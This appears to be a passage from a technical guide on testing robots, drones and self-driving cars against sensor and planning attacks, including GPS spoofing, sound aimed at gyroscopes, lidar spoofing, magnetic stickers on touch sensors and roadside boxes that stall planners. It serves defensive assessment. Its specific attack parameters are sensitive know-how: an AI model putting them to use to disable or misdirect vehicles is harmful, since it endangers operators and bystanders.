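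The trial demonstrated short-term control in three dimensions. Longer control would have been difficult because the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within meters at every moment and anticipate how its autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues thought crashing a drone would be easy by comparison, and that much cruder false signals would be enough to confuse a commercial drone's navigation.

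In June 2013 the team tested a 65-meter yacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*, in the Mediterranean with the captain's cooperation. Bhatti and Humphreys divided the trial into three stages. The false position drifted sideways at half a meter a second, slowly enough to pass for an ocean current. Once the ship was 200 meters off its track, the drift sped up to two meters a second. It stopped at 700 meters, which left the yacht on a course parallel to the intended one. The captain steered to keep the ship's displayed position within 200 meters of the planned line, and every correction took the real ship further away. According to UT Austin, no alarm went off, and the chart showed a straight line while the people on board could feel the ship turn.

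The researchers ran the recorded data through a detector that compared GPS with the ship's compass and assumed speed. It missed the slow stage, so it would have given no warning before the ship was 200 meters off course, which takes less than seven minutes at half a meter a second. It caught the fast stage before the 700-meter mark in four of five runs, which differed only in the timing of the checks. A robot that passes a test with a sudden jump in position may therefore still fail one with a slow drift, so an assessor needs to run both tests.

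Both trials are more than a decade old, and each tested one vehicle with its owner's consent. Modern receivers often use several satellite systems, which was one reason the first spoofing attempt by Kim and colleagues had no effect on their drone. The trials showed that a false position can steer a vehicle, but not how often this would work on a current robot.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Much of the interference that now affects civilian machines comes from armies and police forces aiming at other targets. Galka Reczko (2026) reports in *Phones, drones and ships running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland* that a National Institute of Telecommunications monitoring station recorded long disruptions across all GNSS frequency bands on about 70 percent of days in May and June 2026. Only 10 percent of days in May and 13 percent in June were free of interference. The institute attributes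 the disruption to electronic warfare systems in the Baltic Sea region. Commercial drones can lose reliable position data, and shared bicycles and scooters can appear in the wrong place.

The share of days with GNSS disruption is a poor measure of how long a robot would stand still. Separate measurements in Pomerania, in northern Poland, recorded almost 90 hours of disruption in July 2026, or 12 to 20 percent of the month depending on the method. A robot that halted during every disruption would be available 80 to 88 percent of the time at best. The length of each disruption matters as much as the total. If the 90 hours consisted of 5,400 one-minute gaps, a robot that could navigate for a minute without GNSS would work through all of them. If they came in blocks of several hours, that ability would hardly help. An operator in such a region should log the length of every gap.

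Rental scooters are the closest equivalent to sidewalk robots in the Polish evidence. Their software uses satellite position to limit speed in certain zones. According to gov.pl, a scooter with a false position may brake abruptly on a street where riding is allowed, because the software has placed it in a restricted zone. Customers of car-sharing services have been unable to unlock cars that the app showed in the middle of a bay or in Russia. In both cases, a rule about where the vehicle may go effectively forces it to stop. A delivery robot with a virtual boundary has the same weakness, even if it uses cameras and lidar rather than GNSS to stay on the sidewalk.

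In the United Kingdom, the interference comes from defenses against drones. sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) reports a "dramatic increase" in radio jamming by the military and law enforcement, mainly because more people fly drones and the authorities want to be able to stop misuse. A lawful delivery drone may therefore lose its signal because of jamming aimed at someone else's drone.

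Farm machines depend on GNSS to follow straight rows, and some already steer themselves. Agriland's *Finnish farmers and foresters suffer GPS disruption* reports that interference has left parts of farms in Finland uncultivated. In 2024 a solar storm also disrupted farm work in the United States. 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Farmers' Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season* reports that a John Deere dealership told customers the accuracy of some guidance systems was "extremely compromised". Tractors with sound engines stood idle or went back to manual steering during peak planting season, when delays do the most harm.

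The largest recent counts of affected vehicles come from shipping. In June 2025, GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz affected about 1,600 vessels in one weekend, according to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025). In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) put the number at about 1,000 in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. Many of the ships received false positions, and Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* describes tracks that ran over airports and a nuclear power plant. A ship's officer can see that the vessel is not at an airport, but an unmanned boat or a drone needs software to compare its reported position with its surroundings.

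### Signed satellite signals

One remedy for spoofing is a digital signature that lets the receiver check where the navigation data came from. When Shepard and colleagues recommended this in 2012, the proposals for civilian GPS were at least several years from use and lacked funding. Under those proposals, a receiver would also have checked each satellite's signal only once every five minutes. At the yacht trial's drift of half a meter a second, a false position could move 150 meters between checks.

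Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has offered free signed data to the public since July 2025 through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. Each satellite computes a short tag with a secret key, adds the tag to its data, and broadcasts the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the data and the tag until the key arrives, then checks that they match. A forger cannot compute a valid tag in time, because the key is still secret when the tag is due. The receiver also has to confirm that the key is genuine. It needs roughly correct time from another source as well, because if its clock runs late, an attacker could wait for the key and then send it forged data with a valid tag.

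The signature covers the data in the signal but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. Someone can therefore still shift the position by recording genuine signals and replaying them slightly later. Authentication also does not prevent jamming, and it works only in receivers that support it. Todd Humphreys, who leads the Texas group, said in 2026 that many ships still use only the original civilian GPS signal.

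When a signal fails its signature check, the robot's software must decide what to do next. The attack has little effect if the software discards the suspicious signals and continues with its other sensors, but if it stops the robot instead, the attacker has still halted the operation. An assessor should therefore test both whether the robot rejects a suspicious signal and what it does afterwards.

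### Sound that disturbs a gyroscope

Sound can disrupt the inertial sensors that fill in when a GNSS signal is lost. The gyroscopes in most drones are chips with a tiny mass that vibrates constantly. When the chip rotates, the mass shifts sideways, and the chip measures this shift. Sound at the right pitch can also shake the mass, so that the chip registers a rotation that is not happening.

*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) describes tests of 15 types of gyroscope with a consumer speaker in a sound-absorbing chamber. Sound disturbed seven of them, making their readings fluctuate by up to 31 times as much as normal while the chips lay still. The experiment found no sensitive frequencies for the other eight, but manufacturers' data sheets listed some for five of them, so those five may not be immune.

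The researchers then built two drones, each with a different vulnerable gyroscope and a small speaker fixed ten centimeters above it. The first drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its software used the gyroscope readings without checking them and swung the motors between their lowest and highest permitted speeds to correct a wobble that did not exist. In a simulation, 37 percent of the disturbance was enough to cause these swings.

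The sound did not affect the second drone's flight. It disturbed the gyroscope only around the vertical axis, which determines the drone's heading, and the drone also had a compass to measure heading. The compass would not have helped if the sound had disturbed a different axis.

A speaker mounted on the drone is far from a realistic attack. Son and colleagues calculated that a much more powerful source might work from about 37 meters, but they did not try it on a flying drone. The gyroscopes also date from 2015. However, Kim and colleagues found that newer components have not solved the problem, although drone developers had suggested they would.

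In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) later showed why sound makes some drones crash and not others. They simulated its effect on the PX4 flight program, first entirely in software and then with the program running on a real control board. The results differed because of timing. A drone reads its gyroscope a few hundred times a second, too slowly to follow a vibration caused by sound. If the readings are evenly spaced, the vibration appears as a single false frequency, much as a filmed wheel can seem to turn slowly, and a filter can often remove it. On a real board the intervals vary slightly, which spreads the false signal over many frequencies, including those the drone needs for steering. The filter can then no longer separate the false signal from the real one.

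The variation is harmless in normal flight, so a developer would have no reason to worry about it. For an assessor, it means a drone can pass a software-only test and still crash when the same program runs on the drone's hardware.

### Testing without breaking the law

Most countries prohibit jamming and spoofing in the open air without official permission. Even an authorized transmission can reach people uninvolved in the test. Fox News' *NTSB report ties fatal air ambulance crash to GPS jamming exercise* describes a fatal crash in New Mexico that followed a military exercise involving GPS jamming. Investigators have not yet established the cause.

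Testers can answer most questions about a robot without transmitting a signal. The simplest test is to unplug the GNSS antenna, or block the receiver's messages in software, while the robot drives around a closed course. This shows how far the robot drifts and what it does when it can no longer navigate. The test takes an afternoon and disturbs nobody.

Testing with false positions takes a little more work. A test program can sit between the receiver and the localization software and change the coordinates as they pass. In *Crash, Fail-safe, or Recover*, Dash and Pattabiraman present a tool that uses this method to imitate attacks on six types of sensor, including GPS, gyroscopes and accelerometers, on simulated and real vehicles. They built it because live experiments need specialist operators and risk damage and injury. The method tests everything downstream of the sensor, but it cannot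 show whether the receiver would have rejected a false signal, because it assumes that the sensor has already failed.

An assessor can measure drift using recorded drives. The assessor deletes a minute of GNSS data from the recording, lets the software estimate the route without it, and compares the result with the original positions. The assessor can repeat this at hundreds of points in a single day's recording, but still needs a live or simulated run to see how the robot reacts.

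Testing the receiver itself requires an authorized laboratory, which can send it artificial signals through a cable or in a shielded room that lets no radio waves out. Sound tests should take place in a closed acoustic chamber, first on the bare sensor and then on a drone with its propellers removed. The disturbed readings can then be used in a simulation that runs the flight program on the real control board, as Jeong and colleagues did.

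In 2012, Shepard and colleagues proposed calling a navigation system "spoof-resistant" if, in each of four standard laboratory attacks, it was either unaffected or able to detect the attack. That standard is reasonable for preventing a hijacking but too lenient for an operator who needs the robot to keep working, because a robot that detects every attack and stops each time would pass. The definitions of a good result below are stricter, and each error limit depends on the robot and its surroundings.

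| Test | Good result |
|---|---|
| No GNSS for 10 seconds, one minute and ten minutes | The robot reports the loss, keeps working within its error limit, and stops in a safe place before it exceeds the limit |
| GNSS returns after a long gap | The robot checks the new position and resumes without a sudden turn or a visit from staff |
| Position jumps by 50 meters | The robot ignores the jump, alerts the operator and continues with other sensors |
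| Position drifts by half a meter a second | The robot detects the drift before its real position is outside the limit |
| Sound at the gyroscope | Readings stay within their normal range, or the drone can still land under control |

The operator should run the first test for the worst point on the route as well as for a typical one. For a drone, that means marking on the map where it would come down if it lost GNSS at each stage of the flight. If it would come down on water, a road or a crowd at any stage, it needs a different fail-safe response for that stage or a different route.

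## Testing cameras, lidar, radar and touch sensors

A robot that knows its own position still has to detect what is around it. If one of the sensors it uses for this returns nothing, the fail-safe response usually halts the robot. A false object in its path also halts it. If the sensors miss a real object, the robot carries on and may hit it. A wrong distance can make the robot brake too early or too late, and a delay makes it react late. An assessor looking for forced stops should start with blocked sensors and false objects.

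### Dirt, covers and glare

A camera measures how much light reaches each point on its image sensor. Mud on the lens hides part of the scene, a water drop blurs it, and low sun can turn much of the picture white. Most robot cameras have lenses small enough for a fingertip to cover.

Tape or mud on a lidar's window blocks the laser pulses. On a spinning lidar with a housing ten centimeters across, a strip of tape five centimeters wide blocks about 57 degrees of the view. Ten meters away, the blind area is almost ten meters wide. A speck smaller than the laser beam only weakens the pulses, so the lidar stops detecting dark and distant objects first. Radar works through thin dirt and plastic, but wet snow or metal foil can block it.

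Mirrors can cause false lidar readings without covering the sensor. The pulse bounces off the mirror to another object and back, so the lidar misses the mirror and places the object behind it. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines the deliberate use of mirrors to mislead a driverless car.

Software can find a dirty spot on a camera because the spot stays in the same place while the rest of the picture moves. This check fails when the robot is standing still, and with only one camera, the software may not be able to tell a covered lens from a dark night. If several cameras have overlapping views, the software can compare their images. For lidar, the software can count the missing reflections in each direction, but open sky returns no reflections either, so the software should check directions where the ground ought to return one.

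Driverless cars often have nozzles that spray washer fluid or compressed air on their sensors, and some have wipers or heaters. These remove rain, dust and ice, but not a sticker or paint. Small delivery robots have less room for such equipment, so someone may have to visit the robot to wipe the lens. If that visit takes 20 minutes, a sticker that took two seconds to apply has stopped the robot for that long.

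The test needs only removable tape. The assessor covers a quarter, half and then all of each sensor window, both before the robot sets off and while it is moving on a closed course. A good robot reports which sensor has a problem, slows down, and either continues with its other sensors or stops somewhere out of the way. The assessor should also check whether it resumes by itself after the tape is removed.

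### How a lidar records a false object

A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. Light travels at *c* = 0.3 meters per nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after time *t* has reflected off an object at distance *d* = *ct*/2. A reflection that takes 100 nanoseconds comes from 15 meters away. The lidar repeats this in thousands of directions and combines the measured points into a point cloud. An attacker can add false points by shining laser pulses into the lidar. Placing a false point to within ten centimeters requires the pulse to arrive within 0.7 nanoseconds of the right moment, so the attacker has to know exactly when the lidar will fire.

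*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes how lidar spoofing developed. The first researchers created false points by relaying a lidar's own pulses from another location. Others then learned to control where the points appeared, even very close to the vehicle. Researchers could add about ten points in 2017 and 200 by 2020.

Nearly all the early work used the same lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine models, three older and six newer. With a more precise laser device, they added more than 6,000 points to the VLP-16's point cloud from up to ten meters away, enough to form a recognizable car. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points, so the attack no longer depended on any weakness in the detection software.

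However, the VLP-16 was the only one of seven lidars on which they could create a shape of their choice. A later Velodyne model, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once, so false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. The newer lidars have one or both of two features that manufacturers added to stop neighboring lidars from disturbing one another:

- Timing randomization varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker cannot predict the next one. On one model, the variation was enough to shift false points by up to 45 meters.
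- Pulse fingerprinting appears to send each measurement as two pulses with a particular gap between them, and the lidar ignores reflections that lack this gap. On the Hesai XT32, only 113 false points got through.

A detector can still mistake scattered points for an object. Sato and colleagues fed their measurements into computer-generated scenes with a false car up to 14 meters ahead, and tested five versions of one detector design, each trained on a different dataset. Without timing randomization, the detector reported the false car in 88 to 100 percent of cases. With randomization, the average fell to 10 percent for the version trained on Apollo's data and 16 percent for the one trained on Waymo's, but stayed at 100 percent for the version trained on the nuScenes dataset. That version could report a car from as few as ten points. Such sensitivity may help a robot detect a distant car,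 but it also makes the robot more likely to stop for noise.

Newer lidars resist the insertion of false objects better than the removal of real ones. An attacker can replace each real distance with a random one by firing laser pulses rapidly enough, without knowing when the lidar fires. This is closer to jamming than to spoofing. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. Randomizing the timing of the lidar's pulses offers little protection at the sensor, because a false pulse arrives during every measurement. Fingerprinting the pulses worked much better. The XT32, which uses this defense, lost only about 2 percent of its points in the affected area.

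An Ouster lidar lost only 28 points, mainly because the researchers had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength. That wavelength is not reliable protection, since someone else may have a matching laser.

### False walls and missing pedestrians on a test road

The measurements so far came from stationary lidars at short range. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues moved the experiment to a private road in their 2025 paper, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 kilometers an hour, while a roadside device tracked the lidar from as far as 110 meters away. The researchers measured how often the detector missed a pedestrian standing two meters from the lane.

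With a Livox Horizon lidar, which randomizes its timing, the detector under interference missed the pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 meters away. That is the braking distance at 60 kilometers an hour, not counting reaction time. Without interference, the detector found the pedestrian 76 to 100 percent of the time over the same stretch. The car's speed made little difference.

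The team attacked a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, with a stronger method that exploits partial knowledge of the lidar's scan timing. At 60 kilometers an hour, the detector missed the pedestrian every time from 70 down to 40 meters. Between 40 and 30 meters it missed 87 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent without interference. Between 30 and 20 meters, where braking becomes urgent, it missed 50 percent of the time with interference and 51 percent without, so the experiment shows no effect at that distance.

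Fingerprinting also protects some lidars better than others. The simpler attack from the earlier study defeated it on a third lidar, the Livox Mid-360. Operators cannot judge how much protection the feature gives from its listing on a data sheet.

The clearest evidence of a forced stop comes from the last part of the study, in which a small vehicle drove itself using Autoware, an open-source driving program, and detected obstacles with the VLP-32c. When the researchers added a false wall to the road ahead, the vehicle, traveling at 15 kilometers an hour, stopped and did not move again while the interference lasted. In a second test, they hid an inflatable mock car from the sensor. The vehicle drove into it at about 5 kilometers an hour, after stopping seven meters short of it when there was no interference.

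The VLP-32c was the model into which a chosen shape could not be injected in the earlier measurements. A fake wall needs no particular shape, though, and a crude one was enough to stop the vehicle. But the VLP-32c has predictable timing, which newer lidars lack, and Sato and colleagues warn that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures. Their equipment was costly and could track a lidar only on a flat, straight road, whereas a delivery robot can be stopped with tape.

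The researchers recommend that software check for the random pattern that erased objects leave behind, and that the vehicle at least slow down when it appears. They compare this with Tesla's cars, which show an alert when all three front cameras malfunction. The advice is sensible, but following it can force the robot to stop, so an assessor should repeat the test with the protection switched on and measure how long the robot stands still.

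Electromagnetic interference can disturb a lidar, as lasers can. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *PhantomLiDAR* that it can get into the receiving circuit, the beam-steering parts and the sensors that monitor the lidar's condition, even in devices that manufacturers have tested for electromagnetic compatibility. Zhang and colleagues also list an attack in which false pulses delay detection.

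### Five meters of interference that bent a map

Some robots also use lidar for localization. The software compares each sweep with the one before, works out how far the robot has moved, and adds the new points to a map. Fukunaga and Sugawara, in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, a paper from 2024, tested what random false points do to this process. (SLAM stands for simultaneous localization and mapping.)

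They first measured how many false points they could add to a real VLP-16 at distances of 5 to 40 meters. The number fell by half about every 11 meters, from roughly 50 at 5 meters to five at 40. They then used these figures in a simulation of a car driving through a city at 40 kilometers an hour with no GNSS or inertial sensors. The false points appeared behind the car, where an object detector covering the road ahead would not detect them.

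The simulated road fell by five meters over the first 100 meters and then rose. When the interference lasted for only five meters of driving, the map showed the road as mostly flat, and after 40 meters of interference it showed the road going uphill all the way. Buildings gave the software plenty to match from side to side, but it had little to match vertically, because the sky returns no points and the software discards most points on the road.

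The car's estimated position was still correct when the interference ended. The estimate then drifted, and 125 meters later it was five meters off to one side. In response, the planner turned the route by three degrees, which would have taken the car into the opposite lane after another 35 meters. A tester who watched the robot only during the interference would have recorded no effect, so the test should continue for at least a few hundred meters afterwards.

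This was a simulation of a single street, and the car had nothing to check its lidar against. Fukunaga and Sugawara point out that an ordinary tilt sensor would reveal that the map's slope was wrong. But later work supports the general risk. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports tests on real ground vehicles in which interference caused position errors of more than 4.2 meters in all three localization methods tested, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack meant to work regardless of the surroundings.

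### Altered signs and the cars that ignored them

Camera software has to recognize objects from their appearance because a camera does not time echoes as lidar and radar do. This makes it vulnerable to adversarial examples. Between 2018 and 2022, three research groups printed patterns that hid traffic signs from detectors. The patterns often also worked on models other than those used to design them, with an average success rate of 51.6 percent across the three papers. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes another early experiment, in which a vehicle treated false traffic signs from a projector as real.

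These results attracted wide attention, but few researchers had tried the patterns on cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from leading US brands. They reproduced the three earlier methods, used two public detectors to design patterns with each, and put the patterns on stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour speed limit signs. Not every car recognizes both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles an hour in good light.

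The cars recognized every unaltered sign. They also recognized every altered sign in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, the alterations worked in all three runs, but both combinations involved stop signs and the same car. The alterations' overall success rate was 6.67 percent, about an eighth of the average in the original papers.

One likely reason Wang and colleagues found is that some cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A pattern meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect the sign.

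However, memory cannot fully explain why the patterns failed, because the one car without it recognized every altered sign and the only car fooled by any pattern had it. The patterns probably failed mainly because the researchers designed them using public detectors, which differ from the cars' recognition software.

Memory also makes a false sign more effective, because the car has to detect it only once. If a false stop sign had ten independent chances to be detected, each with a 10 percent probability, it would register in 65 percent of approaches. Wang and colleagues proved mathematically that hiding a sign can never be easier than faking one for a system with this kind of memory. They did not try false signs on the four cars, so the cars' good record against hidden signs is little evidence of whether someone could stop them with false ones.

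The good record also does not show how a driverless vehicle would act on the signs, because the cars only displayed them to a driver. It rests on only three runs per combination, and a pattern that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight.

An attack's success rate against a public detector can be much higher or much lower than its success rate against a car. It was much higher for most of these cars, but one of the two successful patterns fooled the car every time, even though its method had a success rate of only 18.9 percent in its original paper.

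### False distances in radar

Radar measures distance with radio waves. Many vehicle radars send a signal whose frequency rises steadily, by *S* hertz each second. By the time an echo returns from distance *d*, the outgoing signal has moved on to a higher frequency. The radar measures the difference *f* and calculates

*d* = *cf* / (2*S*)

An echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late seems to come from 15 meters farther away. The robot brakes unnecessarily if a false echo makes a vehicle ahead seem closer than it is, and too late if the echo makes the vehicle seem farther away.

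*A Low-Cost Replica-based Distance-Spoofing Attack on Mmwave FMCW Radar* (Miura, Machida and colleagues, 2019), which Sato and colleagues cite, describes an attack that used a copy of the target radar to make the target report false distances. This shows that the sensor can be deceived, but does not establish that a complete vehicle would stop. Many driver-assistance systems give little weight to stationary radar echoes because bridges and metal covers in the road produce them constantly, so a false echo that appears stationary may have no effect.

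As with GNSS, an assessor can shift the readings in software. The most useful test shifts only the radar readings, because it shows whether the robot checks them against its camera and lidar or simply brakes.

The ultrasonic sensors on sidewalk robots also rely on echoes, but they use sound. *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which false echoes hid obstacles from such sensors or made the sensors detect obstacles that did not exist. The paper's own experiments concern robots that work by touch.

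### A sticker that misleads a robot's hand

Many newer robot hands measure how hard they are gripping with magnetic touch sensors, which are small and cheap. Each sensor has a soft pad containing a magnet, with a group of magnetometers (chips that measure magnetic fields) underneath. Pressure on the pad moves the magnet, and software calculates the force from the change in the magnetic field.

Other magnetic fields could distort this measurement, so manufacturers program the software to subtract the readings of neighboring magnetometers from one another. This works because a magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. The field from a device 30 centimeters away differs by only about 2 percent between two chips two millimeters apart, so the subtraction nearly cancels it. A magnet three millimeters from the nearer chip produces a field there 4.6 times as strong as at the other, so most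 of the nearer chip's reading remains after the subtraction, and the software registers it as a force.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues confirmed this on sensors from two manufacturers. Earbuds, a smart band and a speaker had no lasting effect on a sensor from the Chinese company PaXini, even though the earbuds had a stronger field than the small magnet. The magnet, held one centimeter away, made the same sensor report a steady force of 1.53 newtons, about the weight of a 150-gram object, with nothing touching it. The researchers then hid magnets half a millimeter thick under ordinary-looking stickers. An attacker only has to stick one to an object the robot will handle, and can then leave.

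In the main experiment, a small robot arm picked up a paper box, and its gripper stopped closing when the sensor's force reading reached the target. The arm succeeded in all 20 runs without a tag. With a tag that added to the reading, the gripper stopped too soon, and the arm dropped the box after starting to carry it. With a tag that subtracted from the reading, the gripper kept squeezing until it crushed the box.

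The researchers measured the failure rate for the tag that made the gripper let go too early. They shifted the grip away from the tag one millimeter at a time, in four directions, and made 20 attempts to grip at each position. At least 19 of the 20 attempts failed at every position up to eight millimeters away, and the failure rate began to fall at nine millimeters. Many robot arms repeat a movement to within a fraction of a millimeter, so the tag would probably stay within reach of the sensor if the object always arrived in the same position, but often would not if the robot picked parcels from a jumbled bin.

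The second robot was a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, with the sensor on the back of its hand. It had to reach out, touch a vase and pull back, which it did correctly in all 20 runs without a tag. One tag made it pull back before touching the vase, and another made it keep pushing until the vase fell over. The paper gives no failure rate for the humanoid, so these results show only that both errors are possible.

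The early retreat is a forced stop, whereas the dropped box, the crushed box and the fallen vase are wrong actions that damage the goods but not the robot. That damage might cost a warehouse operator more than a halt would.

Both robots used control programs that the researchers had adapted from open-source software, so a commercial system with more checks might withstand the attack better. The attacker also has to know which sensor the robot uses and buy one to design the tag. Touch sensors that work by light, electrical capacitance or resistance are immune to magnets. For magnetic ones, Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose comparing the reported force with the gripper's motor current, which rises when the fingers meet real resistance. They report no test of this check.

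An operator can simulate a similar error without magnets by adding one or two newtons to the force reading in software in one test and subtracting the same amount in another. If the gripper drops or crushes a test object, the robot has no effective second check on its grip.

### Errors, outcomes and evidence by sensor

The outcomes below assume that no other sensor corrects the error.

| Sensor | Typical error | Likely outcome | Best evidence |
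|---|---|---|---|
| Any dirty or covered sensor | No reading in some directions | Forced stop, often until someone cleans it | A tape test on the robot itself |
| Lidar with predictable timing | False object | Forced stop | Sato and colleagues: a self-driving vehicle stayed stopped before a false wall |
| Lidar with timing randomization | Missing object | Collision, or a forced stop if the software notices the noise | Sato and colleagues: the detector missed a pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time down to 20 meters |
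| Lidar used for mapping | Position drifts after the interference ends | Wrong path | Fukunaga and Sugawara: five meters off after 125 meters, in simulation |
| Camera reading traffic signs | Missing sign | Usually none | Wang and colleagues: 28 of 30 combinations failed on commercial cars |
| Radar | Wrong distance | Needless or late braking | Miura and colleagues: false distances at the sensor, with no vehicle test |
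| Magnetic touch sensor | Wrong force | Dropped or crushed object, or an abandoned movement | Zhang, Chen and colleagues: at least 19 of 20 grasps failed with the tag within eight millimeters |

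## Testing whether ordinary objects can make the robot stop

A robot can stop needlessly even when every sensor works and perception describes the scene correctly. Suppose two cardboard boxes stand beside an empty lane. The software measures their size and position accurately, but the planner still treats the lane as impassable. Semantic denial of service means making a planner so cautious that the robot fails its task, even though its software runs as written. Unlike an ordinary denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a computer until it stops responding, this attack leaves the computer working normally but makes it output a decision to stop.

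An attacker using this method needs no transmitter and may not have to touch the robot. Because the boxes are real, comparing the camera data with the lidar data reveals nothing wrong.

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) reported the first systematic search for such weaknesses. They studied the part of a driverless car's planner that decides whether to cruise, stop or change lanes. They counted it as denial of service if the car made an emergency or permanent stop, or gave up a turn or lane change that its route required.

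Earlier researchers had mostly looked for planners that drove too aggressively. Wan and colleagues expected excessive caution to be more common in commercial vehicles, because a single fatal crash can bring lawsuits and halt a company's business. Waymo, Volvo and Uber had already reported that human drivers bullied their self-driving cars, and one Waymo car had trouble leaving stop signs because other drivers kept taking advantage of its caution.

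### Two boxes beside an empty lane

One of the flaws they found, in version 5.0 of Apollo, is simple enough to check by hand. It is in the code that decides whether a lane is wide enough to drive through. The program starts with the lane's left and right edges and adds a 0.4-meter safety buffer to each stationary object. If a buffer reaches into the lane, the program moves the edge of the usable space on that side inward. It then compares the remaining width with the vehicle's width, 2.11 meters by default, and treats the lane as blocked if the space is narrower.

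Take a lane 2.7 meters wide, about the minimum for a city street, with a box 0.1 meters outside each edge. The real gap between the boxes is 2.9 meters. Each buffer reaches 0.3 meters into the lane, so the program computes a usable width of

2.7 − 2 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.1 meters

The gap between the boxes is one centimeter narrower than the car is programmed to drive through. On a single-lane road, the car stops until the boxes are moved, although it could drive down the middle with 39.5 centimeters to spare on each side.

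When boxes sit right at the lane's edges, this rule stops the vehicle in any lane narrower than its own width plus two buffers, which is 2.91 meters with Apollo's default settings. A 3.6-meter highway lane is wide enough for the vehicle to continue. Autoware had a similar rule with a 1.2-meter buffer, and Wan and colleagues calculated that roadside boxes could block it on a single-lane road up to 4.35 meters wide. An assessor who knows a robot's width and buffer can therefore map the vulnerable stretches of a route before running any test.

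### How to tell that a stop is needless

Software can easily detect a collision in a simulation, but it has no obvious way to tell whether a stop was unnecessary. Wan and colleagues solved this with what they call planning invariants. Each one names a driving situation, sets limits on where other objects may be and how they may move, and states what the vehicle should then do. If *C*(*x*) means that object *x* is within its limits, the rule for following a lane is

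if *C*(*x*) holds for every object *x*, the planner must not stop.

The researchers based the limits on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. A box or parked bicycle must be completely off the road. A pedestrian may stand or walk on the sidewalk but must not head toward the car's lane. Another vehicle may follow the car or drive in a different lane if it shows no sign of moving into the car's path. A box in the middle of the lane is outside these limits, so stopping for it does not count as a fault.

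Their tool, PlanFuzz, searches for scenes in which the planner breaks an invariant. It started from 40 simulated drives covering eight situations, including lane changes, intersections and parking. It adds objects at random, moves any that are in a forbidden position to the nearest permitted one, and runs the planner. It then keeps the scenes that came closest to causing a needless stop, alters and recombines them, and runs the planner again.

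The planner's decision alone is a poor guide for this search because it usually stays the same until the car stops. PlanFuzz therefore also reads the comparisons inside the program. In the 2.7-meter lane, moving both boxes from 0.3 to 0.2 meters outside the edges doesn't affect the car's driving, but it reduces the computed width from 2.5 to 2.3 meters. PlanFuzz detects that drop and keeps moving the boxes in the same direction.

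PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw again when it started from a scene that had already led to that flaw. Without guidance from inside the program, it took 208 seconds, and a general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours. PlanFuzz requires the planner's source code, so it suits a developer better than a company that buys finished robots.

### Nine flaws in three planners

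Wan and colleagues tested the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, and found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight could keep the vehicle from reaching its destination, seven of them by causing a permanent stop. The ninth caused an emergency stop. PlanFuzz gave the planners the exact position of every object, so perception errors could not have caused these results.

The flaws involved several kinds of everyday scene:

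- At a stop sign, Apollo waits for every vehicle and bicycle that arrived earlier. It counted bicycles up to five meters from a lane, so the car could wait forever for bicycles that someone had parked off the road.
- Before a lane change, Apollo could treat a car following close behind in the same lane as if it occupied the next one, and give up the maneuver.
- At an intersection with traffic lights, a pedestrian who was standing still or walking away could make the car stop at the crosswalk.

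The team then ran the complete driving software, including perception and control, in a simulator and reproduced one flaw of each type. The simulated Autoware car stopped about ten meters short of two boxes and had not moved half an hour later.

The researchers also tested the Autoware flaw with a real car, a Lincoln equipped with a lidar. They marked out a 3.5-meter lane in a parking lot and put a cardboard box and a trash can beside it. For safety, a person drove while the lidar recorded, and the researchers later ran Autoware on the recording. Autoware detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The flaw therefore does not depend on perfect simulated data, but the test did not show an autonomous car stopping, because the planner never controlled the car.

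Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake, which a patch could fix. The other eight came from wide safety margins or from cautious rules for guessing what other road users intend. Wan and colleagues suggested margins that change with the situation, for example shrinking as the car slows down. If Apollo's buffer fell to 0.3 meters at walking pace, Apollo would compute a width of 2.3 meters for the lane with the two boxes, and the car could creep through. They also suggested software that recognizes suspicious arrangements of roadside objects. They tested neither idea and warned that developers may have tuned the existing margins for safety, so smaller ones could cause crashes.

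### Later tests of cautious planners

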